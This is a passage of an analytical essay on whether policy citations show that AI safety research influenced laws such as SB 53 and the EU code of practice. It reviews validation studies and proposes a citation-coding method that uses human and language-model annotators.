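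| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | 16 companies promise to publish frameworks | Some signatories already had one |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice | Asks developers of the riskiest models to write a framework | Shared people; an instruction in the AI Act |
| September 2025 | SB 53 | Makes large developers publish a framework | Credit in the law; the drafter's statement; dated drafts |
| December 2025 | RAISE Act | Creates a similar duty in New York | The governor's statement |

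The link between the 2023 paper and the company policies is hard to assess. OpenAI and Google DeepMind employed some of its authors and published their policies within a year. But Anthropic published the first one, and none of the paper's authors listed it as an affiliation. Staff at ARC Evals, a safety research group now called METR, were also promoting these policies in September 2023. Companies and researchers were probably developing the idea together, in which case it makes little sense to look for one original paper.

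The next steps are clearer. The British guidance uses the same unusual phrase as Anthropic's policy, "responsible scaling", with one word added. In Seoul, companies that already had policies helped turn them into an international promise, so company practice is the most obvious source of that promise.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and reduce the risks, but it leaves the details to a code of practice. Under Article 56, the EU's AI Office must take account of international approaches when it helps draw up such codes. The people writing the code in 2024 and 2025 therefore had a legal reason to look at the Seoul commitments. These people also included safety researchers such as Markus Anderljung, who was a vice-chair, and Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the working groups.

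The code differs in part from what was agreed in Seoul. Developers give their frameworks to the AI Office, and have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Companies that wanted to keep the details private may have argued for this, but we would need to compare the consultation responses with the successive drafts to find out.

### What the California report contributed

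SB 53 has the best-documented link between expert advice and a law. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and they published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. At that point SB 53 dealt mainly with protecting whistleblowers and creating a public computing cluster. In July, Wiener added the duty to publish a safety framework and said he had based it on the group's recommendations. The findings at the start of the law also credit the group by name.

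Wiener didn't get the idea from the report, even though a credit, a drafter's statement and a change between two dated drafts all point to it as the source. A year earlier, SB 1047 would already have required developers to write and publish a safety protocol.

The report more likely changed what the governor would accept. SB 53 omits SB 1047's requirements for yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down, and it concentrates on transparency, which the experts had recommended. In Boswell's terms, Wiener used the report to substantiate a position he already held. If Newsom would have vetoed SB 53 without the report, this symbolic use also influenced the law.

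Industry support is another possible explanation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and pointed out that it and other leading developers already published safety frameworks. A duty that requires little new work from the main companies is easier to pass, regardless of what experts recommend.

Company pressure can also weaken a rule. Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, describes reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks persuaded President Trump to drop an executive order on frontier models in May 2026. He later issued a version with softer requirements. If the reports are right, a researcher who looked only for papers behind the final version would miss the main reason for its content, because the text doesn't show the three men's influence.

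Politics affects the timing too. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Jess Whittlestone, one of the six main authors on *Frontier AI Regulation*, says policymakers' interest in safety has "waxed and waned dramatically". The summit series began in Britain as the AI Safety Summit, but by Paris in 2025 it was called the AI Action Summit, and Vice-President JD Vance said there that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The research had not got weaker over that time. Whittlestone suggests preparing detailed proposals for the next time interest rises. If that works, the time between a paper and a law will depend mainly on events unrelated to the paper.

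### Do relationships matter more than papers?

People link AI safety research to these laws better than references do, which is consistent with the argument of *Troubling translation* (Oduro, Marwick, Johnson and Meyer, 2025). The paper is about sociotechnical research, which looks at technology together with the people and institutions that use it. Researchers are often told to "translate" their findings for policymakers, for example by writing shorter and plainer summaries. Oduro and colleagues argue from two case studies that this advice overlooks how policymaking works, and that meaningful relationships are key to getting research into AI governance.

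Two cases can show how relationships helped, but not how often they help. A study of successes would also leave out any researchers with good contacts who failed to change a policy. Three of the four authors work at the Data & Society Research Institute, which has an interest in the conclusion because it supports a network of more than 500 researchers, practitioners and officials who, according to Data & Society's *Public Technology Leadership Collaborative*, "cultivate trust-based relationships". The finding may still be right, and it fits the history of *Frontier AI Regulation* well.

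Several people connected with that paper later worked directly on policy. Jade Leung, another of its main authors, was at OpenAI in 2023 and by November 2025 was the UK Prime Minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the government's AI Security Institute. Rishi Bommasani gave feedback on the paper and became a lead writer of the California report. Any of them could have drawn on the paper without citing it.

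These careers don't show that the paper got its ideas into policy. Governments may have hired or consulted these people for their general expertise, and the people may have changed their views since 2023. Former officials also object to the suggestion that outside groups worked through them. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser, said in a reply quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* that he had answered only to Biden and senior staff. He added that Congress had created the arrangement he was hired under to bring technical academics into government.

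Some research reaches officials without being published. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists three routes to impact: sharing findings with policymakers in the UK, the US and elsewhere; developing international standards; and working with AI companies. The institute also says it can't publish all of its research objectives because the work is sensitive. These plans aren't evidence of influence, but if they succeed, a count of citations will miss much of their effect.

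### What institutes claim for themselves

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Anderljung works, gives a fuller account of its policy work than most. The table lists some of the claims in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) alongside what an outsider could check.

| GovAI's claim | Possible independent evidence | What this would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Anderljung was a vice-chair for the EU code | The Commission's list of chairs and vice-chairs, which confirms it | Which measures he wrote or changed |
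| Staff advised on the scope of the AI Act through the Commission's research centre | The Commission's later guidance | Whether the advice changed it |
| Staff gave AI companies feedback on their safety frameworks | Differences between versions of the frameworks | Whether other advisers asked for the same changes |
| Former fellows work at the AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind | Public staff pages and CVs | Whether they use what they learned at GovAI |

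GovAI words these claims carefully. It says that its staff "provided research and expertise", not that any law would have been different without them. But readers could easily mistake a list of such activities for a list of successes, and donors are among those with the most reason to read it. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024.

Double counting is likely because RAND and GovAI have shared a funder. GovAI's donors include Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy when it gave money to RAND. If RAND credits its advice for the reporting rule in Biden's order, and GovAI credits its staff's research, the funder could record two successes for one rule that lasted less than 15 months.

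An institute could make its claims much easier to test by publishing its advice, with dates, after the negotiations ended. Anyone could then compare the last draft before the advice with the first draft after it. This would be fairly simple for the EU code, because the Commission published several drafts. The White House published no drafts of Biden's order, so a test would depend on its drafters releasing their records.

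## Do policy citations agree with independent evidence of influence?

Before relying on citation counts, we should check whether they agree with other evidence of influence. Researchers call this a test of convergent validity, which is the degree to which different measures of the same thing give similar results.

Policy citations should be compared with a measure of influence on policy in particular, not of the benefits of research in general. The people applying that measure shouldn't base their judgement on the citations. It should also cover research that changed nothing, because a collection of successes can't show how often a cited paper had no effect. The main comparisons so far fall short of this standard.

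### Impact case studies in the UK

The UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF) assesses university research and helps determine universities' funding. In 2014 it graded the effects of research outside academia for the first time. Universities submitted 6,637 four-page case studies, and expert panels gave each one between one and four stars. According to LSE (2022), about 20% of the case studies were about informing government policy.

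*Do altmetrics assess societal impact in a comparable way to case studies?* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Adams, 2018) compares papers cited in the case studies with papers that universities had submitted as examples of their best research. For each field and year, it divides the odds that policy documents mention a case-study paper by the odds that they mention one of the other papers. For example, if policy documents mention 20 of 100 case-study papers and 100 of 1,000 other papers, the odds ratio is (20 / 80) / (100 / 900), or 2.25.

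Policy documents were more likely to mention the case-study papers, as we would expect if citations reflected influence. But universities chose the case studies and could offer policy documents as evidence of impact, so some may have chosen research partly because a government report cited it.

The second test compared policy mentions with the panels' impact grades across universities and found a correlation close to zero or negative. Bornmann and colleagues suggest that the panels were looking for a causal link between research and a change in the world, whereas a mention shows only that the research received attention.

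That may be right, but the test was weak. The REF doesn't publish grades for individual case studies, so the researchers had to use averages for whole universities, which combine policy advice with new drugs and spin-out companies. Most grades were also high, with about three-quarters of case studies getting three or four stars. And the policy mentions came from Altmetric, which misses many citations that Overton finds.

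Szomszor and Adie ran a similar test with Overton's data, separating the results by subject. They compared the share of a university's case studies that got four stars with the share of the underlying papers that ranked highly for policy citations. The table shows some of the correlations.

| Subject | Papers in top 10% for policy citations | Papers in top 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Aeronautical and mechanical engineering | 0.49* | 0.64* |
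| Economics | 0.52* | 0.33 |
| Education | 0.46* | 0.40* |
| Social work and social policy | 0.24 | 0.32* |
| Computer science | 0.27* | 0.30* |
| Politics and international studies | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Public health | −0.20 | 0.24 |

\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.

Fifteen of the 36 subjects had a significant correlation for at least one of the three cut-offs tested, more than we would expect by chance. Oddly, the correlation is strong in engineering, where most impact probably has little to do with policy, and not significant in politics or public health. Perhaps universities with prominent engineering departments do well on both measures for other reasons. In computer science, the correlation is 0.30, so policy citations account for only about 9% of the variation in grades.

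### What researchers tell their funders

Szomszor and Adie also used the reports that UK researchers must send their funders, which include any influence on policy. Across 67,702 projects, the number of policy outcomes researchers reported correlated at 0.42 with the project's citations in Overton.

This agreement is closer, but the size of the projects could explain much of it. A project that produces fifty papers will tend to have more citations and more outcomes to report than one that produces a single paper, even if the citations are unrelated to the outcomes. Comparing citations per paper with outcomes per paper would have reduced this problem.

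The two sources are not fully independent either, because a citation in a policy document was one of the outcomes researchers could report. When Szomszor and Adie counted only those reported citations, the correlation fell to 0.32, although it should have risen if the researchers and the database were recording the same thing. Overton's owner funded the study, which is a reason to want a replication but doesn't invalidate the results.

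Researchers also miss citations of their own work. Times Higher Education's *Policy influence of UK research 'severely underestimated'* (2022) describes an analysis in which Overton had policy references for hundreds more projects than the funders' records did. These references show only that someone cited the research and the researchers did not report it, which is not enough to establish the influence claimed in the headline.

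In the study of diabetes guidelines, expert ratings of the research were a more independent check, but the experts rated how much the research benefited patients and caregivers, not how much it influenced the guideline writers' decisions.

### Telling Brazilian mayors about research

An experiment can show influence directly, by giving research to some governments and not others. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports such an experiment with the mayors of 1,818 Brazilian municipalities who were attending a convention in 2016. The researchers invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter described trials in which such letters had increased payment and gave the mayors a short printed brief.

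Fifteen to 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities. In the group without invitations, 32% of municipalities sent tax reminders. Attending the session raised that share by an estimated 10 percentage points, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 0 to 21 points). Only 38% of invited mayors attended, so the invitation raised the share by about 4 points.

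This is still some of the best evidence that research can change what governments do, though it doesn't show which part of the session mattered. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that some mayors may have adopted the letters just because they heard of them, and that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. The letters were also cheap and uncontroversial, unlike a rule that stops a company from releasing an AI model.

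A citation count would probably have missed this influence completely. A municipality has no reason to cite a trial from Peru in a letter telling residents when their property tax is due, and it can start sending these letters without publishing a policy document. The compute threshold in Biden's executive order raises a similar problem, but in that case nobody withheld the research from a comparison group.

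The experiment also shows how easily citations could lead us to overestimate influence. About 42% of the mayors who attended the session ended up using reminders. If they would otherwise have used them at the same rate as the comparison group, 32% would have done so anyway. If each municipality in the 42% had published a report citing the trials, about three-quarters of the citations would have come from places that would have sent reminders without the session.

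In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues tested whether research changed the beliefs of 764 municipal officials. The officials first estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores, then saw the result of a real study. On average, they moved their estimates towards the result and gave more weight to larger studies. About a quarter didn't change their estimates.

### When cities run their own trials

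We might expect governments to act on research more often if they helped produce it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments test small changes to their communications. A typical trial compared two versions of a letter or email, such as one asking people to pay a fine. City staff helped design each trial and received a short report on the results.

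The cities later adopted the new version in only 20 cases, or 27%. The strength of the evidence made surprisingly little difference:

| Feature of the trial | Cities that adopted the new version |
|---|---|
| Estimated effect was negative | 25% |
| Positive but not statistically significant | 25% |
| Positive and statistically significant | 30% |
| City had already been sending a similar message | 67% (14 of 21) |
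| City had created the message for the trial | 12% (6 of 52) |

DellaVigna and colleagues think organisational inertia is the main explanation. A city that already sends a letter every month only has to change the wording, but if the letter was created for the trial, the city has to find staff and set up a new routine. When the team asked city employees what would help them adopt successful changes, the employees ranked support from decision-makers near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

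The team did not randomly assign cities to have existing letters, so something else about those cases could explain part of the gap. The gap remained when they compared trials within the same city, which makes it less likely that the cause was some cities being better run. DellaVigna and colleagues also estimated a larger effect in Brazilian municipalities that already sent some kind of reminder, which fits this pattern, although they caution that another model could explain the result.

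These trials suggest that even documents that discuss research at length can be poor evidence of influence. Each city had a report about its own trial, and when DellaVigna and colleagues spoke to staff years later, 14 of the 15 who said they remembered the results recalled them correctly. In most cases the city still didn't adopt the new version. A citation count that included the trial reports would record plenty of research use in cities where the research didn't change what residents received.

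But research can also lead a government not to adopt something. If a trial finds that a new letter doesn't work and the city drops it, the research may have had the right effect. Likewise, a government might read a paper on the weaknesses of an AI test and decide not to require the test. Decisions not to act rarely produce a document that cites the research.

### Why well-known papers get more policy citations

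Some researchers study which features of a paper predict policy citations, rather than comparing those citations with outside evidence. *Which kind of research papers influence policymaking* (Dorta-González, 2025) analysed 149,557 articles from journals on politics and policy. Citations by other researchers were the strongest predictor, with a standardised coefficient of 0.247. Articles one standard deviation higher on scholarly citations were thus about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on policy citations, after allowing for the other factors. The coefficient for news coverage was only 0.057, and the one for posts on X was small and negative.

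Dorta-González suggests that policymakers see highly cited research as more trustworthy. But the same correlation would appear if officials found famous papers first in a search, or added them to a finished draft because critics respect them. The study contains no information about how officials chose the papers.

Together, the model's 19 predictors explain only about 16% of the variation in policy citations, so a paper's academic fame is a poor guide to whether a policy document will cite it.

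The results also depend heavily on the sample. *Societal and scientific impact of policy research* (Dorta-González, Rodríguez-Caro and Dorta-González, 2024) covers almost 125,000 articles from journals with "policy" in their titles. In that study, scholarly citations had a coefficient of just 0.009 and mattered less than news mentions. We shouldn't assume either ranking holds for AI safety papers, many of which aren't published in journals.

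### Why the parties cite different papers

Politics also affects which papers get cited. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) examined about 49,000 documents from US congressional committees and 191,000 from think tanks with a clear political leaning. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled ones. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as those from right-leaning ones.

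The two parties also cited different research. Among papers with at least two citations from congressional committees, 31% had citations from both parties. Furnas and colleagues estimated that this figure would have been about 59% if party had made no difference. To get that estimate, they shuffled the party labels while keeping each paper's and each party's total number of citations the same.

The gap arises partly because the parties work on different issues, but it remained when the researchers compared documents with nearly identical titles. For example, when two think tanks each wrote about the minimum wage, the left-leaning one cited papers on who gains and loses income, while the right-leaning one cited almost exclusively papers on jobs and labour supply. Only one of the 62 papers they cited appeared in both documents.

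This could be symbolic use, but it could also be sincere. Someone who cares most about poverty has good reason to read about incomes, and someone who worries about unemployment has good reason to read about jobs. Both could learn a lot from what they read and still cite almost entirely different papers.

The party may not have chosen the papers cited in congressional hearings. The documents include statements by witnesses, who bring their own references, so a committee's citations can change when a new chair invites different experts, even if no member reads any of the papers.

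Looking for papers that both parties cite yields citations that are harder to explain by one side's needs, but it also selects more heavily for famous papers. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that papers cited by both parties had 63 times as many scholarly citations as the average paper in their field, compared with about 35 times for papers that only one party cited.

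Restricting the study to papers cited by both sides would also leave few papers in AI. In computer science, citations from both sides occurred at only 20–25% of the rate we would expect if party made no difference. An AI safety paper with several policy citations in the US may well have received them all from one side.

### The paper on debt and growth

Even a famous policy paper's influence can be uncertain. "Growth in a Time of Debt", a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, reported that economic growth was much lower in countries whose public debt exceeded 90% of national income. Politicians who wanted to cut spending cited it. In 2013, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst showed that a spreadsheet error, missing data and an unusual way of weighting countries had exaggerated the drop in growth. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error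 but maintained that high debt was associated with slower growth.

*The Risks Of Using Research-Based Evidence In Policymaking* (Social Science Space, 2023) reports that policy documents from 23 countries had cited the paper 320 times by December 2023, some of them almost a decade after the critique. The article, written by an analyst at Overton, gives the example of an International Monetary Fund report on low-carbon policy that cites the paper but none of the work that disputes it.

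Social Science Space says that governments used the paper to shape spending cuts in the US and UK. The number of citations can't establish this. Citations from after 2013 played no part in decisions made in 2010, and some may have been criticisms. Governments also had other reasons to cut spending, including large deficits after the financial crisis and fear that investors would stop lending to them, as they had to Greece. A finance minister who had already decided on cuts could have cited the paper to justify them.

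How governments reacted when the errors came out can't settle whether they had relied on Reinhart and Rogoff's paper. A government that had relied on it might still have kept cutting spending because it was following a budget it had already announced, or because it accepted Reinhart and Rogoff's defence. The US cities left most of their own successful trials unused, so we can't assume that a government would quickly undo a policy after learning that a study behind it was flawed.

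Better evidence would come from documents written in the months before the cuts, such as budget drafts, advice from officials, and records of which options ministers had rejected and why. If the planned cuts grew after officials read the paper, and officials cited its debt threshold as the reason in their advice, the case for influence would be fairly strong. If the planned cuts stayed the same, ministers probably used the paper more to defend the cuts than to decide on them.

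## How could the relevance check be run on AI safety papers?

Governments seldom publish the early drafts and advice that could show influence. A small team could still use published documents to check whether the AI safety papers that governments cite fit the citing passages better than similar papers they don't cite, and how often those passages draw on something specific in the papers. These checks would measure the papers' relevance and use but wouldn't show whether they influenced governments.

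The study would extend the check that Mokarrama and Alhoori ran on youth research:

1. Choose the policy documents and sort them by type.
2. Go through every reference, footnote and link, and list the works on AI safety.
3. Check that each work exists.
4. Extract the citing passage.
5. Score the passage against the cited paper and against similar uncited papers.
6. Have two people code what each citation does.
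7. Test a language model against their coding.

### Choosing the documents

AGORA is a good place to start. It is an archive of more than 1,000 laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that deal directly with AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintains it through its Emerging Technology Observatory. Each entry lists the document's status (proposed, enacted or defunct), and most include the full text. The archive keeps changing, so the team should say which version it used, such as version 1.30.0 from Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026).

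The Emerging Technology Observatory warns in its *Documentation* that AGORA skews towards the United States, that staff collect foreign documents ad hoc, and that it leaves out general laws that also apply to AI. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, offer an open dataset of 101 more documents, which would help correct the skew towards the United States. The team would probably have to add many national strategies and expert reports by hand.

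AGORA's annotators also flag parts of a document that have no practical effect, such as explanatory preambles. The team should keep these parts, because a preamble is one of the more likely places in a law to find a reference. It should also take references from the official PDF, because the Observatory describes its text files as unofficial copies that may have been reformatted, and footnotes could easily have been lost.

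### Choosing the papers and passages

The team should start with the works that the policy documents cite, because a list of papers drawn up in advance would miss unexpected sources. Two people should separately decide which of these works count as AI safety research. They should include preprints, think-tank papers, company reports and forum posts, and treat a preprint and its published version as one work. Since the field has no sharp boundary, they should report results with and without borderline cases. They should also mark works whose authors helped write the policy document that cites them.

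For most citations, the passage would be the sentence containing the reference and the sentences immediately before and after it. Overton points out that some policy documents have a bibliography but never refer to it in the text. The team should record works cited only in this way as having no citing passage, because dropping them would remove many token citations from the results.

Before scoring a passage, the team should delete the cited paper's title and authors' names from it, because a sentence that names *Frontier AI Regulation* will look similar to that paper whatever else the sentence contains.

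### Choosing the uncited papers

To give the scores a baseline, the team would compare each cited paper with uncited papers on the same topic, from the same year and available before the policy document. Someone who doesn't know the results should choose the uncited papers. Governments tend to cite famous papers, so the team should also compare the cited papers with uncited ones that have about as many scholarly citations. If the cited papers outscore only obscure ones, officials may have picked them more for their fame than for their relevance.

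Length can distort the comparison if each work is scored by its paragraph most similar to the citing passage. A report with 2,000 paragraphs has far more chances of a close match than a paper with 50. To correct for this, the team could compare abstracts or draw the same number of paragraphs from each work.

Before running the study, the team should test the embedding model on pairs whose relevance people have already judged. The study would then need about 194 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60% at the usual 5% significance level.

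### Coding what each citation does

The coding scheme should be short and avoid motives, which coders usually can't see.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| What does the passage take from the work? | Nothing; only its topic; something specific, such as a finding, definition, method or proposal |
| What does the passage do? | Gives background; supports a factual claim; supports a recommendation or rule; disagrees with the work |
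| Does it describe the work accurately? | Yes; overstates it; gets it wrong; can't tell |

A citation is "substantive" if the citing passage uses something specific from the cited work. Singapore's officials adapted their definition of AI agents from the International AI Safety Report, so that citation would qualify. Their "See" footnote to an essay would count only if coders found something specific from the essay in the text.

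Coders have to open the cited work to answer the accuracy question. For example, Mokarrama and Alhoori write that 47% of the references in the New South Wales obesity documents concerned obesity research. The study they cite, by Newson and colleagues, found instead that 47% of the documents cited such research. The citation is relevant and substantive, but it misstates what the 47% measures.

Two people should code every passage separately, and a third should settle disagreements. The team should also test whether outsiders can follow its written instructions. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes a scheme for classifying statements about the results of EU summits. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the original, trained coders scored 0.78, but independent coders who had only the published instructions scored about 0.43.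 The original team had apparently learned rules that it never wrote down.

Tai and Li recommend reading a sample of the cases where a model and the human coders disagree, and working out whether the error is in the model's answer, the human label or the instructions. Researchers then rewrite only the instructions that caused errors, and test the new wording on passages they had set aside.

Good agreement wouldn't prove the coding is right. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) warns that human coders can share an overly conservative reading, in which case a model's answer may be better than theirs. An expert could judge a sample of the answers without knowing whether a person or a model gave them.

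### How well do language models code policy texts?

Recent models do well on simple yes-or-no questions. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models and three doctoral students classify texts from 14 political science studies. In the seven studies where the students agreed most, their average agreement was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had agreement with them of between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, the students' average agreement was 0.28, and the same models' agreement with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44.

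The students had no training or practice on these tasks, so a trained team might agree more closely than any of the models did. When Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer instructions for one task, agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too. Two of the weaker models got worse, perhaps because the new instructions were more complicated.

Models do much worse with long lists of similar categories. In *Right Domain, Wrong Code*, Li and Fang (2026) asked eight models to assign sentences from party manifestos to 56 policy categories. The best model chose the right category 48% of the time and the right broad area 65% of the time. Most of the models ran with little or no extended reasoning, and stronger models may score higher. Human coders also struggled with this scheme in an older test on English-language excerpts, matching the official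 answers about 47% of the time for one text and 60% for another.

These results support asking a model whether a passage takes something specific from the cited work, and leaving finer distinctions to people. Bezerra and Amancio found that adding abstracts and author lists to the citing sentence helped some models but made results significantly worse on one of their two tests. The team should therefore try its prompt with and without the paper's abstract.

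Even a model with stable overall accuracy can give different answers about the same text. Li and Fang raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, but 24% to 36% of the answers changed. A study could therefore run the check twice and find nearly the same share of substantive citations, but classify different citations as substantive each time. That would matter a great deal to a funder interested in one particular paper.

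The team could have people recheck passages on which several models disagree. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, models disagreed with one another about three times as much on texts that had divided the students.

According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, researchers from CSET and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have already used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify over 950 AGORA documents by risk and sector. They chose it after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents.

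Six documents are too few to reveal every kind of mistake. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* reports that the model tended to mark a risk as covered only because the text contained language about governance. The model also misapplied the category "governance failure" so badly that the researchers could not use that result. This happened even though the scoring rules state that describing governance structures is not enough. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reproduces those rules. A model coding citations might similarly label a citation substantive because the passage around it sounds important.

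### Correcting the model's count

The team can correct for such mistakes if it knows how often the model makes them. Sensitivity is the share of truly substantive citations that the model labels substantive. Specificity is the share of other citations that it correctly labels as not substantive. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that dates from 1978:

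true share = (model's share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the model labels 40% of citations substantive, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.80. The true share is then (0.40 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.65, or about 31%.

We can check this with a hypothetical set of 1,000 citations, of which 308 are substantive. The model correctly labels 262 of these as substantive, but it also mislabels 138 of the other 692 as substantive. So 138 of the 400 citations it labels substantive, more than a third, are mistakes.

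The correction can also raise the estimated share. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this formula for a model that judged whether two reviewers' comments were similar. The model had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. If a model with those error rates labelled 40% of citations substantive, the true share would be about 44%.

The formula becomes unstable for a poor model because its denominator is close to zero. With a sensitivity of 0.55 and a specificity of 0.60, a model's share of 45% gives a true share of 33%, while a model's share of 47% gives a true share of 47%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this instability.

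The formula also assumes that the error rates are the same for all passages. A model might easily recognise substantive citations in expert reports, which discuss their sources, but miss them in short strategy documents. If it has enough passages, the team should measure the error rates separately for each type of document. It should use a random sample, because checking only the passages on which models disagree would make the model look worse than it is.

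### How many passages the study needs

Suppose that people code all the passages and that about 30% turn out to be substantive. For a margin of error of five percentage points, the study needs this many independent passages:

n = 1.96² × 0.30 × 0.70 / 0.05² ≈ 323

Passages from the same document are not independent, because the same officials probably wrote them and followed the same habits. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance. It is 0 if passages from one document are no more alike than passages from different documents, and 1 if they are all the same. With m passages from each document, the required sample grows by a factor of:

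1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

With ten passages from each document and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. The study then needs about 614 passages from 62 documents. If coding takes ten minutes a passage, each of the two coders would need about 100 hours.

The same calculation shows why the team shouldn't rely on a few long reports. With a correlation of 0.1, 200 passages from one report provide about as much information as ten independent passages. The team would do better to take ten passages at random from each of many documents. The unweighted result would describe citations in a typical document. To describe citations as a whole, the team would have to give long reports more weight.

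There may not be 62 suitable documents with ten AI safety citations each. In that case, the team should code every citation it can find and report the result as a description of those documents.

A language model would not necessarily reduce the work. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected share:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

Here p is the share of passages the model labels substantive, t is that share corrected for the model's errors, s is the model's sensitivity and c is its specificity. The model labels n passages, and people code m₁ substantive and m₀ other passages to measure its error rates. The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

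Suppose people code 300 random passages and find that 92 are substantive and 208 are not. If we ignore the similarity between passages from the same document, the margin of error for the corrected share is at least 6.7 points, no matter how many more passages the model labels. The 300 hand-coded passages alone give a margin of 5.2 points, so using this model and formula would make the estimate less precise.

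Another method starts with the share in the hand-coded passages and adjusts it if the model finds a higher or lower share in the remaining passages. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a version called PPI++, which could reduce the margin in this example to about 4.1 points at best. But Lee and colleagues show that methods of this kind can be biased if the hand-coded passages differ systematically from the rest. With a few hundred citations, a small team would do better to read them all, but a model is worth using when there are thousands.

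### Where the check works and what to add

| Documents | References to expect | Does the check work? | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reports for governments | Many | Yes | A count without self-citations |
| Guidance and standards | Some, often in footnotes | Yes, for passages with references | Comparison of successive versions |
| Impact assessments and committee analyses | Varies | Yes, if they cover the rule in question | Consultation responses |
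| National strategies | Few or none | Rarely; usually too few for percentages | Concept search and interviews |
| Statutes and executive orders | Almost none | No | Concept search, drafts and interviews |

The check works best on expert reports, which are often the furthest from a government decision. An overall percentage alone would therefore mainly reflect how experts cite one another. The team should report results for each type of document separately, along with how many documents of that type cited no AI safety research.

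For documents without references, the team could search for distinctive phrases or ideas from AI safety papers, such as a particular list of dangerous capabilities. The team should choose these before reading the documents, since it is easy to find a resemblance afterwards and decide it was distinctive.

This search needs a baseline too. The team could run the same search with phrases from papers published after the policy documents, since the officials who wrote the documents are unlikely to have read those papers. If 12 of 100 phrases from earlier papers appear in the documents, and 9 of 100 from later papers do, most of the 12 matches are probably coincidences or come from shared sources. The comparison is imperfect because some phrases in the later papers may come from the policy documents.

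Interviews with drafters can fill some of the remaining gaps. The interviewer should start by asking where a passage came from, without naming any paper. The drafter should see a list of papers only later, and the list should include similar papers that the document doesn't cite. If drafters say they remember using many of the uncited papers, their memories of using the cited ones are less convincing. The interviewer could also request dated drafts or emails and ask whether anyone used a chatbot to find sources.

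The most important question to ask in an interview is what the drafter would have written without the paper. The answer will still be a guess, but a drafter who can describe the earlier plan and show a draft of it provides much better evidence than a citation. The team should pick passages for these interviews at random, rather than only picking those where the paper seems to have had an influence.

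### How authors and institutes could game the measure

If funders began to reward high scores, researchers would have reasons to raise them without doing more useful work. The similarity score is the easiest to raise, because an author could rewrite a preprint's abstract in the language of a new AI strategy. The team can prevent this by scoring the version that was online before the strategy came out.

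Coding is harder to game, but an institute could still send officials a ready-made paragraph that cites its own paper. If officials pasted it into a document, coders would count the citation as substantive. The officials would really have used the institute's text, but the paper might have added nothing to it. Comparing the document with published consultation responses would reveal some of these cases, but not those where the paragraph arrived by private email.

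A concept search would reward institutes for renaming old ideas. If officials adopted the new name, the institute would get credit for the idea as well. To prevent this, coders would need to trace the idea back to earlier papers that used different words. Institutes could also split one project into several papers and ask officials to cite them all, so counting projects would be safer than counting papers.

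The people running the study could influence the result as well. An institute evaluating itself could compare its papers with poorly matched ones, or try several models and report only the most flattering result. It should publish its plan in advance and let someone else choose the comparison papers.

The greater danger is that the measure would change which research gets done. Officials more readily cite papers that support their plans than papers that criticise them, so a funder who paid for citations would reward researchers for agreeing with governments. Such funding would also discourage confidential advice, and studies that persuade a government to drop a bad idea, since neither is likely to produce a citation.

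Careful rules can't remove that incentive, but a funder could avoid most of it by using the check to decide which claims of influence to investigate and basing grants on what the investigations find.
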